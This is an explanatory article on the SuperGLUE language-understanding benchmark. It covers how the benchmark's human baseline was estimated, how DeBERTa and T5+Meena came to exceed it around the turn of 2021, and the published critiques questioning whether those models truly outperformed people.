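# SuperGLUE and the first language models to pass its human baseline

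## What did SuperGLUE test, and where did its human score come from?

In early January 2021, two language models had scores above the estimated human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English tasks published in 2019 to measure how well computer systems understand text. Microsoft announced a score of 90.3 for its model DeBERTa, and Google's T5+Meena had 90.2.

SuperGLUE is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing AI systems. The 89.8 is its human baseline, the estimated score of people on the same tasks. No system had passed it before, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, and Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI". How meaningful the comparison is depends on what the tasks require and how the 89.8 was obtained.

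Both systems are pretrained language models, which are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first pretrain the model on large amounts of unlabelled text. In pretraining for DeBERTa and Google's earlier model BERT, the training software masks some of the words, the model predicts them from the words around them, and the software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Nobody has to write out answers, since the text already contains them. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as a few thousand questions with the right answers attached.

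### Why GLUE needed a successor

SuperGLUE succeeded the benchmark GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine tasks from existing datasets, each involving single sentences or pairs of sentences, and averaged a system's results into one score. Scores rose quickly, from 63.7 for the strongest early system with no pretraining beyond single words to 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT and 80.2 for BERT.

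In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) then found that people scored 87.1 on GLUE's nine tasks. The best system scored 83.9 when they wrote, on 24 May 2019, and 88.4 by early July. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), a team from New York University, Facebook AI Research, the University of Washington and DeepMind, concluded in *SuperGLUE* that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress, even though systems were still far behind people on some of the linguistic phenomena it tested. This is usually called saturation, meaning that top scores are so high that the benchmark no longer separates better systems from worse ones.

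The team put out a public call for SuperGLUE tasks and received about 30 proposals. Each task had to test whether a system can understand and reason about English text. It had to be too hard for the best systems at the time but solvable by most college-educated English speakers, which ruled out material such as medical notes and scientific papers. It also needed public training data, a licence for research use, a fairly simple format, and an automatic measure that agrees well with human judgement. Some text-generation tasks failed this last requirement.

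The team then fine-tuned BERT on the remaining candidate tasks and obtained human scores for them. It dropped several tasks because BERT matched or beat the human score. On PAWS, which tests whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and the human estimate was 84%. The team also dropped a task on judging whether search queries are well formed because people led BERT by too little, 88.4% to 82.3%.

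SuperGLUE included a task only if people were clearly ahead of BERT on it, so some of the initial human lead came from how the tasks were selected. The benchmark is a sample of the things BERT was bad at in 2019, which is a narrower range than "language understanding" suggests.

### The eight tasks

Two of the eight tasks, RTE and WSC, came from GLUE, where they had been the hardest. Several tasks involve entailment, where the truth of one text makes another true.

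| Task | What the system must do | Training items | Test items | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a Wikipedia passage | 9,427 | 3,245 | accuracy |
| CB | Say whether a text entails a clause within it, contradicts it or leaves it open | 250 | 250 | accuracy, F1 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier of two causes or effects | 400 | 500 | accuracy |
| MultiRC | Mark each candidate answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false | 27,243 | 9,693 | F1, exact match |
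| ReCoRD | Fill in the name missing from a statement about a news article | 100,730 | 10,000 | F1, exact match |
| RTE | Say whether one text entails another | 2,490 | 3,000 | accuracy |
| WiC | Say whether a word has the same sense in two snippets | 5,428 | 1,400 | accuracy |
| WSC | Say whether a pronoun refers to a given noun phrase | 554 | 146 | accuracy |

The sizes come from the files distributed by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. They differ notably from those printed by Wang and colleagues for three tasks. The paper gives RTE's test size as 300, which must be a slip. SuperGLUE reuses GLUE's RTE data, for which Wang, Singh and colleagues gave 3,000, and the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, also has 3,000. WiC has 5,428 training items, but the paper gives 6,000. The paper's figures for MultiRC, 5,100 and 1,800, appear to count questions rather than answers.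 Each question has about five candidate answers, and the system has to judge every one.

One COPA item gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and two possible causes, that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. To choose the right one, a reader has to know that shadows need light, which the sentence doesn't mention.

WSC is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles designed to require everyday knowledge. In one example, Mark tells Pete many lies about himself, and Pete puts them in his book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful", and the system must say whether "He" is Pete. Grammar allows either man, but the answer is no, because Mark is the one who lied. That example comes from the development set, a third portion of the data that developers use to check their work along the way. According to TensorFlow's description, the test items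 are instead more straightforward sentences from fiction, with more noun phrases to choose from but little or no ambiguity.

Accuracy is simply the share of items that a system gets right. F1 is useful where some answers are much rarer than others or where a question has several right answers. It combines precision (of the answers the system marked true, how many were true) with recall (of the true answers, how many the system found):

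F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Exact match is stricter than F1 and gives credit only for a completely correct answer. In one MultiRC example, a story about a birthday party is followed by a question about whether Susan's sick friend recovered, with five candidate answers, three of them true. A system that accepts two of the true answers and rejects the rest has a precision of 1 and a recall of two thirds. Its F1 on that question is 0.8, but its exact match is zero because it missed a true answer. In ReCoRD, F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words in a name, and in CB it is the average of three F1 values, one for each possible label.

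SuperGLUE also has two diagnostic sets, which test for particular abilities or biases and do not count towards the score. The broad one, which GLUE already had, contains 1,104 sentence pairs, each tagged with what it tests, such as negation, quantifiers or world knowledge. Wang, Singh and colleagues made the pairs by editing real sentences as little as possible, to leave few shortcuts, which are patterns in a dataset that give the right answer without the ability being tested. The second set, Winogender, has 356 items in pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and a system whose answer changes with the pronoun shows gender bias. Stable answers prove little by themselves, because a system that gives the same answer to every item is also stable.

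SuperGLUE accepted any system that could produce predictions for the tasks. A team could fine-tune a separate copy of a model for each task, or enter an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several trained models into one answer. Teams could use almost any outside data, public or private. They could not use the unlabelled test items in development, share information between test items, or draw on the dictionary material from which WiC's labels came. The correct test answers stayed private, and teams could submit only twice a day and six times a month, which made it harder to tune a system to the answers by trial and error.

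### The scoring rule and the 89.8

The SuperGLUE score is the unweighted average of eight task scores. If a task has two measures, its score is their average. Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for unequal weights. As a result, WSC, with 146 test items, counts as much as ReCoRD, with 10,000. One more correct answer adds almost 0.09 to the final score if it is on WSC, but only about 0.001 if it is on ReCoRD.

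For people, CB has an F1 of 95.8 and an accuracy of 98.9, which makes 97.35. MultiRC has 81.8 and 51.9, which makes 66.85, and ReCoRD has 91.7 and 91.3, which makes 91.5. The other five tasks have one measure each. In the order of the table:

(89.0 + 97.35 + 100 + 66.85 + 91.5 + 93.6 + 80.0 + 100) / 8 = 718.3 / 8 = 89.79

The human average of 89.8 is rounded, and one task, MultiRC, lowers it considerably. The human answers on MultiRC were completely right for only about half of the questions. Without MultiRC, the human average would be 93.1.

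These eight numbers come from several groups of people who took different tests. Four of them, for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD, come from earlier papers. The RTE figure of 93.6 comes from Nangia and Bowman, who gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples. Workers needed at least 65% right in practice to continue. Nangia and Bowman deliberately set this threshold low because it was meant only to encourage a reasonable effort. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test items, and the majority answer counted.

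For BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC, Wang and colleagues ran a similar procedure themselves, hiring workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid workers an average of $23.75 an hour.

1. Workers read the instructions for a task and a page of frequently asked questions, then labelled up to 30 examples from the development set. After each one they could check their answer against the correct label.
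2. Those who had done at least five examples, and whose results were at or above the median of all the workers in training, qualified for the real thing.
3. The team drew 100 test items at random for each task. For WSC it used the whole test set.
4. Five qualified workers answered each item, and the majority vote became the human answer.
5. The team compared these votes with the official labels, and the result was the human score for the task.

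For CB, workers rated on a seven-point scale how certain the speaker was that a statement was true, and the team then collapsed the seven points into the three labels. The practice examples were harder than the test examples because they came from the part of the data on which the original annotators had disagreed.

The human score on these four tasks therefore comes from the votes of a small panel of non-experts with a little practice, and no individual had to reach it. Nangia and Bowman used much the same method and called their own estimate conservative.

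The team compared the human score of 89.8 with the scores of BERT and BERT++, a version that had extra training on related datasets before fine-tuning on four of the tasks. Always giving the most common answer scored 47.1, BERT scored 69.0, and BERT++ scored 71.5, 18.3 points below the human score. Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gaps to be challenging to close. The gaps were about ten points on BoolQ, CB and WiC. The widest was on WSC, where the workers' votes were right on every item and both versions of BERT scored 64.3, slightly below the 65.1 earned by answering "no" every time.

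## How did DeBERTa and T5+Meena pass the human score, and which was first?

Wang and colleagues published BERT++'s score of 71.5 in May 2019. Facebook's RoBERTa then scored 84.6, and Google's T5 scored 88.9 in October 2019, which closed most of the gap between BERT++ and people. Models did not close the last point until December 2020.

### From BERT++ to T5

RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was trained differently. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) set out to replicate BERT and concluded that it was "significantly undertrained". They expanded the pretraining text from 16 GB to over 160 GB and trained on about 4 billion sequences in all, compared with BERT's 256 million.

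Two other changes by Liu and colleagues mattered less. They dropped BERT's second pretraining exercise, predicting whether two passages follow each other in the original text, and they picked new words to mask each time they fed a sequence to the model. In their tests on small models, each change moved the results by about a point or less, so most of RoBERTa's 13-point gain on SuperGLUE probably came from more text and more training. Some of the new text may have suited the benchmark unusually well. It included 31 GB of web pages filtered to resemble the stories in Winograd schemas, and RoBERTa scored 89.0 on WSC, the pronoun task, against 64.3 for BERT++, a difference that accounts for 3 of the 13 points.

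T5, introduced by Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, was a larger departure because it treated every task as reading and writing text. For an entailment item, T5 receives the two sentences with a label naming the task and writes "entailment" or "not_entailment". In pretraining, the model fills in short runs of text that have been removed, 15% of the total. The team pretrained T5 on about 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from a cleaned-up crawl of the web, with labelled tasks mixed in. They then fine-tuned it on each SuperGLUE task separately.

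Raffel and colleagues trained five sizes of T5, which shows fairly directly what size contributed:

| Parameters | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 |
| 220 million | 76.2 |
| 770 million | 82.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 86.4 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 |

The 770-million-parameter version of T5 scored below RoBERTa, so T5 took the lead only at larger sizes. Each roughly fourfold increase in size also raised the score by less than the one before.

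Raffel and colleagues reported a score of 88.9 for T5, but the leaderboard later showed 89.3. The eight task scores they printed match the leaderboard's exactly and average 89.25, so the extra 0.4 doesn't seem to reflect a better model.

### How DeBERTa works

BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and DeBERTa are all transformers. A transformer represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer updates that vector with information from the other words. An attention score for each pair of words determines how much one word contributes to the other's vector.

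Word order has to enter this calculation somewhere. BERT adds a vector for a word's position to the vector for its content before the first layer, and after that only the sum is available. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, kept the two vectors separate and computed the attention score from both, which they call disentangled attention. For words i and j the score is:

score(i, j) = Qc(i)·Kc(j) + Qc(i)·Kr(i→j) + Kc(j)·Qr(j→i)

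The letter c marks vectors that come from content, and r marks vectors that come from relative position. The notation i→j means the distance and direction from i to j. Q ("query") and K ("key") are learned transformations of these vectors, Q for the word that receives information and K for the word that supplies it. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a high number when the vectors match well.

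Take the phrase "deep learning", with "deep" as i and "learning" as j.

1. The content-to-content term compares "deep" with "learning", regardless of where they stand.
2. The content-to-position term compares "deep" with the position one place to its right, regardless of which word is there.
3. The position-to-content term compares "learning" with the position one place to its left, again regardless of the word there.

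With invented numbers, the three terms might be 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, for a score of 4.5. If the same two words were 40 places apart, the first term could still be 2.0 while the other two fell to 0.2 and 0.1, for a score of 2.3. "Learning" would then contribute much less to the updated vector for "deep". The model divides each score by √(3d), where d is the length of the vectors, to keep training stable. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.

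Earlier methods with relative positions used only the first two terms. He and colleagues added the third because the attention between two words depends on both the words and their relative positions. They left out a fourth, position-to-position, because it adds little when positions are relative.

Relative positions are sometimes not enough to predict a masked word. He and colleagues give the sentence "a new store opened beside the new mall", with "store" and "mall" masked. Both gaps come directly after "new", but only the first is the subject of the sentence. The model can use their absolute positions, third and eighth in the sentence, to distinguish them. BERT adds absolute positions at the input, whereas DeBERTa adds them after all the transformer layers, just before it predicts the masked words, in a component called the enhanced mask decoder.

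The last new element, SiFT (scale-invariant fine-tuning), is used only during fine-tuning. It makes small changes to the word vectors of a training example and trains the model to give the same output as before. This should make the model less sensitive to small differences in its input. Word vectors vary in size, though, and vary more in larger models, which can make such training unstable. SiFT therefore normalises the vectors to a common scale before changing them.

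### What raised DeBERTa's score?

He and colleagues tested their design by removing parts of it from a small, 12-layer model. The largest effects were on RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils:

| Model | RACE accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete small DeBERTa | 71.7 |
| Without the mask decoder | 70.3 |
| Without the position-to-content term | 69.6 |
| Without the content-to-position term | 69.3 |
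| RoBERTa, retrained in the same setting | 66.8 |

The evidence is better for the attention method than for the mask decoder. Removing the decoder lowered accuracy on MNLI, a large entailment dataset, from 86.3 to 86.1, which is within the range of 86.1 to 86.5 for individual runs of the complete model. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes a later system, Vega v2, that uses DeBERTa's attention method but not its mask decoder. The team found the decoder "useless" in preliminary tests but published no figures from them.

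None of these tests used SuperGLUE, and the model that passed the human score was much larger than the small one. It has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and pretraining took 30 days on 256 graphics processors. T5 has 11 billion parameters, but the difference in parameters somewhat overstates the difference in computation. T5 uses separate networks to process its input and produce its output, which Raffel and colleagues point out doubles the number of parameters for a similar amount of computation.

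To get from their earlier 24-layer model to the 48-layer one, He and colleagues used longer vectors, increased the pretraining text from 78 GB to 160 GB, and built a new vocabulary of 128,000 word pieces. They also added a layer that combines neighbouring word pieces and used SiFT in fine-tuning. The paper gives no SuperGLUE score for the 24-layer model or for the 48-layer model without SiFT, so it does not show which changes produced the gain.

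Scores on RTE, the entailment task that GLUE and SuperGLUE share, give a rough indication of how much each change contributed. On its development set, RoBERTa scored 86.6. The 24-layer DeBERTa, which is similar in size and had half as much pretraining text, scored 88.3. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 93.9, and SiFT raised that to 96.5. The new design added about 2 points, the larger model with its other changes added between 5 and 6, and SiFT added between 2 and 3. These figures are imprecise because the set has fewer than 300 items, but they suggest that disentangled attention accounted for a fairly small part of the improvement.

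On SuperGLUE, the single large model scored 89.9 and an ensemble scored 90.3. The ensemble did better on three tasks (CB, COPA and WiC) and matched the single model on the other five.

### What is known about T5+Meena?

Google had not described its system when VentureBeat reported on the two scores in January 2021. The name suggested that it combined T5 with Meena, a chatbot Google had presented a year earlier, but it was unclear how a chatbot could help with classification and reading tasks.

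*Towards Zero-Label Language Learning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) offered a likely answer in September 2021. It described a Google system called T5+UDG, where UDG stands for unsupervised data generation. The usual way to apply a large language model to a task without fine-tuning is to show it a few solved examples and have it answer a new one. Wang, Yu and colleagues instead gave a model up to 32 examples without answers and a description of the answer they wanted, and had it write a new example to fit that answer.

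For COPA, the task about causes and effects, the model received the sentence "My computer screen went blank" and the word "Because", and wrote "The power went out." For WSC, it received the name Ann and the pronoun "She", and wrote two sentences in which Ann has a run of bad luck and "She never wins at cards." These examples include their answers, so they can be used as training data.

The team then fine-tuned the public 11-billion-parameter T5 on the original labelled data and the generated examples. This model scored 90.4, against 89.3 for T5 without the generated examples. Two thirds of the improvement came from COPA and WSC, which have little training data. Given the test set sizes, this was about 16 more correct answers on COPA and 4 more on WSC. Without those 20 answers, the system would have scored about 89.6 and stayed below the human baseline.

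Wang, Yu and colleagues never mention T5+Meena, but strong evidence suggests that they were describing the same system. Their generator was a variant of the language model in Google's Meena paper, trained on more data. They also claim they were the first to pass the human score, in December 2020, when T5+Meena was Google's entry.

T5+UDG is most likely a slightly improved version of T5+Meena under a new name. The best evidence is their task scores, which are identical on CB, MultiRC, ReCoRD and WiC (seven figures in all). On the other four tasks, T5+UDG is ahead by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Two independently trained systems would be very unlikely to agree so closely. A top-ten list that Zhong and colleagues copied from the leaderboard in October 2022 also has no entry called T5+Meena. It has a T5 entry at 90.4 with T5+UDG's scores, though they print the name as "T5+UKG".

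### Which model was first?

Both companies have claimed to be first, and the published dates don't fit together neatly:

- **20 December 2020.** In a footnote to their 2021 paper, Wang, Yu and colleagues state that their method was the first to surpass human performance "as of Dec 20, 2020".
- **29 December 2020.** He and colleagues give this date for the single DeBERTa model's 89.9, and they also describe it as the first score above the human one.
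- **4 January 2021.** Jack Clark, in *Import AI 230*, an issue of his AI newsletter, had Google in the lead with 90. He wrote that Microsoft had "very briefly" been on top with 89.9 before Google overtook it in the last days of 2020.
- **5 January 2021.** Windows Central's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* gives this date for Google's 90.2, and concludes that DeBERTa was not the first model to beat the human baseline.
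- **6 January 2021.** The DeBERTa ensemble led the leaderboard with 90.3.

A model therefore first passed the human score in December 2020. Windows Central's date for Google cannot be when Google passed it, because Clark had reported both companies above 89.8 the day before. It may be the date of an improved submission, which would also explain why Clark's figure was 90 and the later one 90.2.

Microsoft was probably the first to lead the public leaderboard with a score above the human one, though Google may have had such a score earlier. Clark, writing within days of the events, put Microsoft ahead of Google on the leaderboard. The claim that Google was earlier comes from its own researchers, who made it nine months later. Both accounts could be right if Google had its result by 20 December but the leaderboard showed it only after Microsoft's.

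The single DeBERTa model barely passed the human baseline. Its task scores average 89.88 and the human scores average 89.79, and one more correct answer on WSC would add about as much as that 0.09-point difference. Google's T5+Meena passed more clearly, with 90.2. If T5+Meena was a single model, as the later T5+UDG was, this was also the best single-model score at the time. Microsoft needed an ensemble to beat it.

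Accounts also differ on how long after SuperGLUE's launch models passed the human score. The SuperGLUE paper appeared in May 2019, about 19 months before they did. A gap of 18 months would mean the benchmark launched in early summer 2019. VentureBeat dated the launch to late 2019, which would make the gap little more than a year, and Clark dated it to early 2019.

### Scores after January 2021

Progress was slow after that, partly because so little room remained. By 8 October 2022, seven systems were above the human baseline on the list that Zhong and colleagues copied:

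| System | Developer | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Vega v2 | JD.com and universities | 91.3 |
| ST-MoE-32B | Google | 91.2 |
| Turing NLR v5 | Microsoft | 90.9 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | Baidu | 90.6 |
| PaLM | Google | 90.4 |
| T5+UDG | Google | 90.4 |
| DeBERTa (ensemble) | Microsoft | 90.3 |

The best score had risen by one point in 21 months. Model size no longer explained much of the ranking. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, 360 times as many as a single DeBERTa model, and scored 0.1 points more than the DeBERTa ensemble. Turing NLR v5 has 5.4 billion parameters. It was pretrained to find and correct words that a second language model had replaced, according to Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining*.

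Vega v2 has 6 billion parameters. After ordinary pretraining, Zhong and colleagues found words that the model still predicted badly and trained it further on those. In "Thomas Edison was an American inventor", for example, the model had given "excellent" a slightly higher probability than "American". For the tasks with the least training data, they also reused what the model had learned on related tasks.

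All of Vega v2's lead over DeBERTa came from CB, COPA, RTE and WSC. On the other four tasks it was level or slightly behind. To narrow the gap between training and test data, Zhong and colleagues had the model label examples and then trained it on those labels. They do not say whether the examples included unlabelled test items, which SuperGLUE did not allow teams to use in development.

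## Did the two models do better than people?

DeBERTa and T5+Meena each scored higher than people on three of SuperGLUE's eight tasks and lower on the other five. Most of their advantage came from MultiRC, the task of judging candidate answers to questions about a paragraph.

Microsoft claimed more broadly that DeBERTa "surpasses human performance on the SuperGLUE benchmark". Its researchers called this a milestone toward general AI, but immediately added that the model was "by no means reaching the human-level intelligence of NLU" (natural language understanding). They explained that people can apply what they have learned elsewhere to a new task with few or no examples.

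*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, makes the claim more exactly. Models had passed the human average, but not necessarily human performance on every task.

### The phrase "human parity"

Microsoft had described several earlier results as "human parity", but it did not use the phrase in the DeBERTa announcement. Parity is a weaker claim than surpassing people, and Microsoft's earlier parity claims show how much such comparisons depend on the human score.

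In 2016 Microsoft announced human parity in speech recognition. Its system got 5.9% of the words wrong in a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, about the same as professional transcribers. Other researchers then measured human error again, using several transcribers and a more careful procedure, and got a rate of 5.1%. In 2017 Microsoft announced that its improved system had also reached 5.1%. Microsoft's *New Advancements in Spoken Language Processing* (2019), which lists the company's parity results, gives 2017 as the date for speech.

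*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined a system as being at human parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of its translations and those of human translations. The paper noted that parity does not mean the system outperforms people, and that its parity result holds only for one test set. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) then had raters compare whole documents as well as single sentences. The raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents, because some errors are hard or impossible to spot in one sentence.

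Microsoft later used the phrase "human parity" more loosely. When it introduced Turing NLR v5, it claimed human parity on the entailment dataset MNLI, where the model scored 92.5 against 92.4 for people. Its researchers also wrote *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA*, about a system that answers everyday-knowledge questions. In a post titled *Azure AI milestone*, Microsoft wrote that the same result, 89.4% against 88.9% for people, "surpasses human performance".

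### The scores task by task

The differences below come from the task scores that He and colleagues published. A plus means that the model scored higher than people.

| Task | People | DeBERTa ensemble | T5+Meena |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| CB | 97.35 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| COPA | 100 | −1.6 | −2.6 |
| MultiRC | 66.85 | +9.1 | +8.8 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| RTE | 93.6 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
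| WiC | 80.0 | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| WSC | 100 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| Average | 89.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

The models' overall lead depends on MultiRC. On the other seven tasks, people average 93.1, compared with 92.3 for the DeBERTa ensemble and slightly less for T5+Meena.

The human score on MultiRC was also unusually easy to beat. RoBERTa had already beaten people on both MultiRC measures, despite scoring more than five points below them on SuperGLUE as a whole. When T5 outscored people on MultiRC and ReCoRD in 2019, Raffel and colleagues suggested that the measures for these two tasks may favour machine predictions, but they didn't test this.

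The human score on BoolQ comes from only 100 questions, so each question is worth one point on the task and an eighth of a point on the average. The differences between the DeBERTa ensemble's scores and the human scores on the eight tasks add up to 4.0 points. Four more correct human answers on BoolQ would therefore have tied people with the ensemble and put them ahead of T5+Meena. One extra correct answer would have been enough to put them ahead of the single DeBERTa model.

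Confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for a true score, are now a standard way to deal with small human samples. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on tasks such as classifying texts and rating their similarity, but people did only 20 to 50 items per task. The team therefore gave every human score a 95% confidence interval and treated a model as different from people only if the model's score fell outside it.

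By the same method, 89 correct answers out of 100 on SuperGLUE's BoolQ task give a human interval of about 81 to 94. The DeBERTa ensemble's score of 90.4 is well inside it. The ensemble's scores on COPA, RTE, WiC and the accuracy measure of CB are also inside the human intervals. Only three differences are too large for sampling error to explain. The model did better on MultiRC and ReCoRD, and people did better on WSC.

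Sampling error on BoolQ and WiC alone makes the human average uncertain by almost one point in either direction, about twice the ensemble's lead. In the terms Hassan and colleagues used, "parity" would have described the average result better than "surpasses". Parity is not a demanding standard, however, because the interval around the human score widens when people answer fewer items, making it easier for a model to score within it.

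### Were the conditions the same?

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) argues in detail against the comparison. Its first objection is that the models answered every test item, while people answered 3% of them on BoolQ, 17% on RTE, 20% on COPA, 21% on WiC and 40% on CB.

This matters for the overall average because BoolQ alone could have reversed the result. It does not explain the models' lead on MultiRC or ReCoRD, since people answered the full test sets for those tasks, as they did for WSC.

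Testing people on a sample of questions is fine if someone checks that the sample resembles the full set. In *TASE* (2025), a test of fine-grained language skills in three languages, people answered 200 of the 1,000 items in each task, and the researchers found that results on the sample closely matched results on the full set. An even simpler check for BoolQ is to score the models on the same 100 questions that people answered.

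The second objection is that the human scores were calculated in different ways. Most are based on the majority vote of five people, or four on MultiRC. The WiC score is the average of four people's individual scores, which ranged from 79 to 82.

If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because a confusing item confuses many people at once. Still, a vote would probably have raised the human score on WiC, where people were already ahead.

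Pay also varied. Workers earned $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, about $17 on RTE and $23.75 on the four tasks that Wang and colleagues measured themselves. The rate for MultiRC is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may be one reason people did poorly on ReCoRD, and that pay might also help explain the MultiRC result. This is plausible but speculative, because nobody tested better-paid workers on the same items. Still, two of the three wins were on ReCoRD and MultiRC, which somewhat weakens the case that the models did better than people.

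Declerck and colleagues add that the number and background of the annotators are often missing. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and any important differences from the AI test. SuperGLUE's human baseline of 89.8 would only partly meet this standard. Wang and colleagues described their own procedure in some detail, but half of the task scores come from four other studies with their own rules.

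### Wrong and disputed answers

Some of SuperGLUE's official answers are wrong. One MultiRC paragraph is a news report about the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt, who died at 81, and the question is how old he was when he died. Declerck and colleagues found that the official labels for the four candidate answers contradict one another. "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" count as true, but "81" and "80" count as false.

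A careful reader would accept both versions of 81 and reject both versions of 80. That reader would get an F1 of 0.5 and an exact match of zero on this question when scored against the official labels.

Such errors lower the scores of people and models alike if they are random. They give models an advantage only if they follow a pattern, which a model can learn from the training examples but a person with a few minutes of practice can't. Declerck and colleagues describe one such pattern in CB, where a clause is usually labeled "false" if the speaker says "I don't think" before it. They object that not thinking something is true doesn't make it false. But people outscored both models on CB, so this pattern can't have lowered people's scores much.

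The examples also come from a search for problems in tasks where the human score looked suspiciously low. Declerck and colleagues say one kind of fault is very frequent in MultiRC, but they give no error rate for any task. We therefore cannot calculate how much of the nine-point difference on MultiRC would remain if the labels were corrected.

Even where a label isn't plainly wrong, it may be one defensible answer among several. At a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 participants judged six WiC items, in each of which the same word appears in two contexts. The majority disagreed with the dataset on three of the six:

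| Word | Two contexts | Official answer | Votes for "same sense" | Votes for "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | a dead telephone line; a dedicated line | same | 11 | 14 |
| fall | to fall asleep; to fall to pieces | same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | a depressing picture of life in Poland; no clear picture of himself | different | 18 | 7 |

This experiment is small, and its six items don't appear to be a random sample. At least three are also on the critics' list of ambiguous or wrongly labelled items. Still, the experiment shows that a score of 80 on WiC need not mean that people misunderstood a fifth of the sentences, because some of the "mistakes" may be disagreements with a dictionary about where one sense ends and another begins.

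*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) suggests treating accuracy as agreement with the annotators who supplied the official labels, since they can make mistakes. In these terms, DeBERTa agreed with MultiRC's official labels more often than the human testers did, which is a smaller achievement than reading better than they did.

The *HUME* team drew a similar conclusion about a task that involved naming the emotion in a text. The best model scored 75.4, far outside the interval around the human score of 45.8. But the people agreed poorly with one another, at 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team suspected that the model had fitted the quirks of the labels and was not better at recognising emotions. MultiRC also has a low human score and a large model lead, but without a published measure of agreement it is hard to say how similar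 the two cases are.

### Thirty examples against a hundred thousand

People saw up to 30 practice examples before taking the tests that Wang and colleagues ran. The models had the full training sets, which ranged from 250 examples for CB to about 101,000 for ReCoRD. The only tasks on which both models beat people were ReCoRD, BoolQ and MultiRC. ReCoRD and BoolQ are among the tasks with the most training examples. MultiRC is too if every candidate answer counts as an example, but if each question counts as one, it has fewer than WiC, where people did better.

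That pattern suggests that the amount of training data matters, but all three tasks also consist of questions about a passage, and models may be better at those. Later results suggest that the amount of data isn't the only factor. Among the five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues list, the best scored 98.6 on CB's F1 measure, against 95.8 for people, even though the task has only 250 training examples. None of the five matched people on COPA, WiC or WSC.

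Nangia and Bowman's study of GLUE provides better evidence, because they varied the amount of training data. One GLUE task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT had an F1 of 72.1 with 364,000 training examples, and people had 59.5 with 20 practice examples. When they fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 examples, its F1 fell to 55.8, below the human score.

They also had trouble writing short instructions that matched the labels on the Quora task. A large training set therefore contains information about the dataset makers' criteria that the human participants never received. This gives the model a real advantage for a company that wants to sort questions by exactly those criteria, but it is weak evidence that the model understands questions better than people do.

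### In defence of the human score

The people who built the human baselines did not present them as the best that humans can do. Nangia and Bowman, who both also worked on SuperGLUE, called their GLUE estimate conservative and had evidence for it. Their crowdworkers scored 66.4 on a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, whereas linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. This answers the charge that the creators oversold the baseline, but it doesn't support the claim that models are better than people, because a conservative human score is easier to beat.

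Majority voting probably raised the panels' scores above what an ordinary person working alone would have achieved. The case that the models did better than a typical crudely trained crowdworker is therefore stronger than the published scores suggest. The DeBERTa ensemble also combines several predictions, so comparing it with a panel of people is fairly natural.

A single number also doesn't show how much people differ. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a study of how well people and models understand implied meaning in Slovene, calculated each person's accuracy. The human average was around 85%, but on the hardest type of item the standard deviation between individuals was as large as 16 points. With that much variation, a model at the human average does better than many people and worse than many others.

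Nangia and Bowman also tried to find out how much unclear items hurt people. They kept only the GLUE items on which all five workers gave the same answer, and scored both people and BERT on those:

| | People | BERT | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled items | 87.1 | 80.5 | 6.6 |
| Unanimous items only | 93.7 | 83.5 | 10.2 |

The human lead grew by 3.6 points according to these figures, though the paper's text gives 3.1. People overtook BERT on two tasks, one on paraphrases and one on matching questions to answers. Nangia and Bowman concluded that imprecise guidelines had lowered people's scores.

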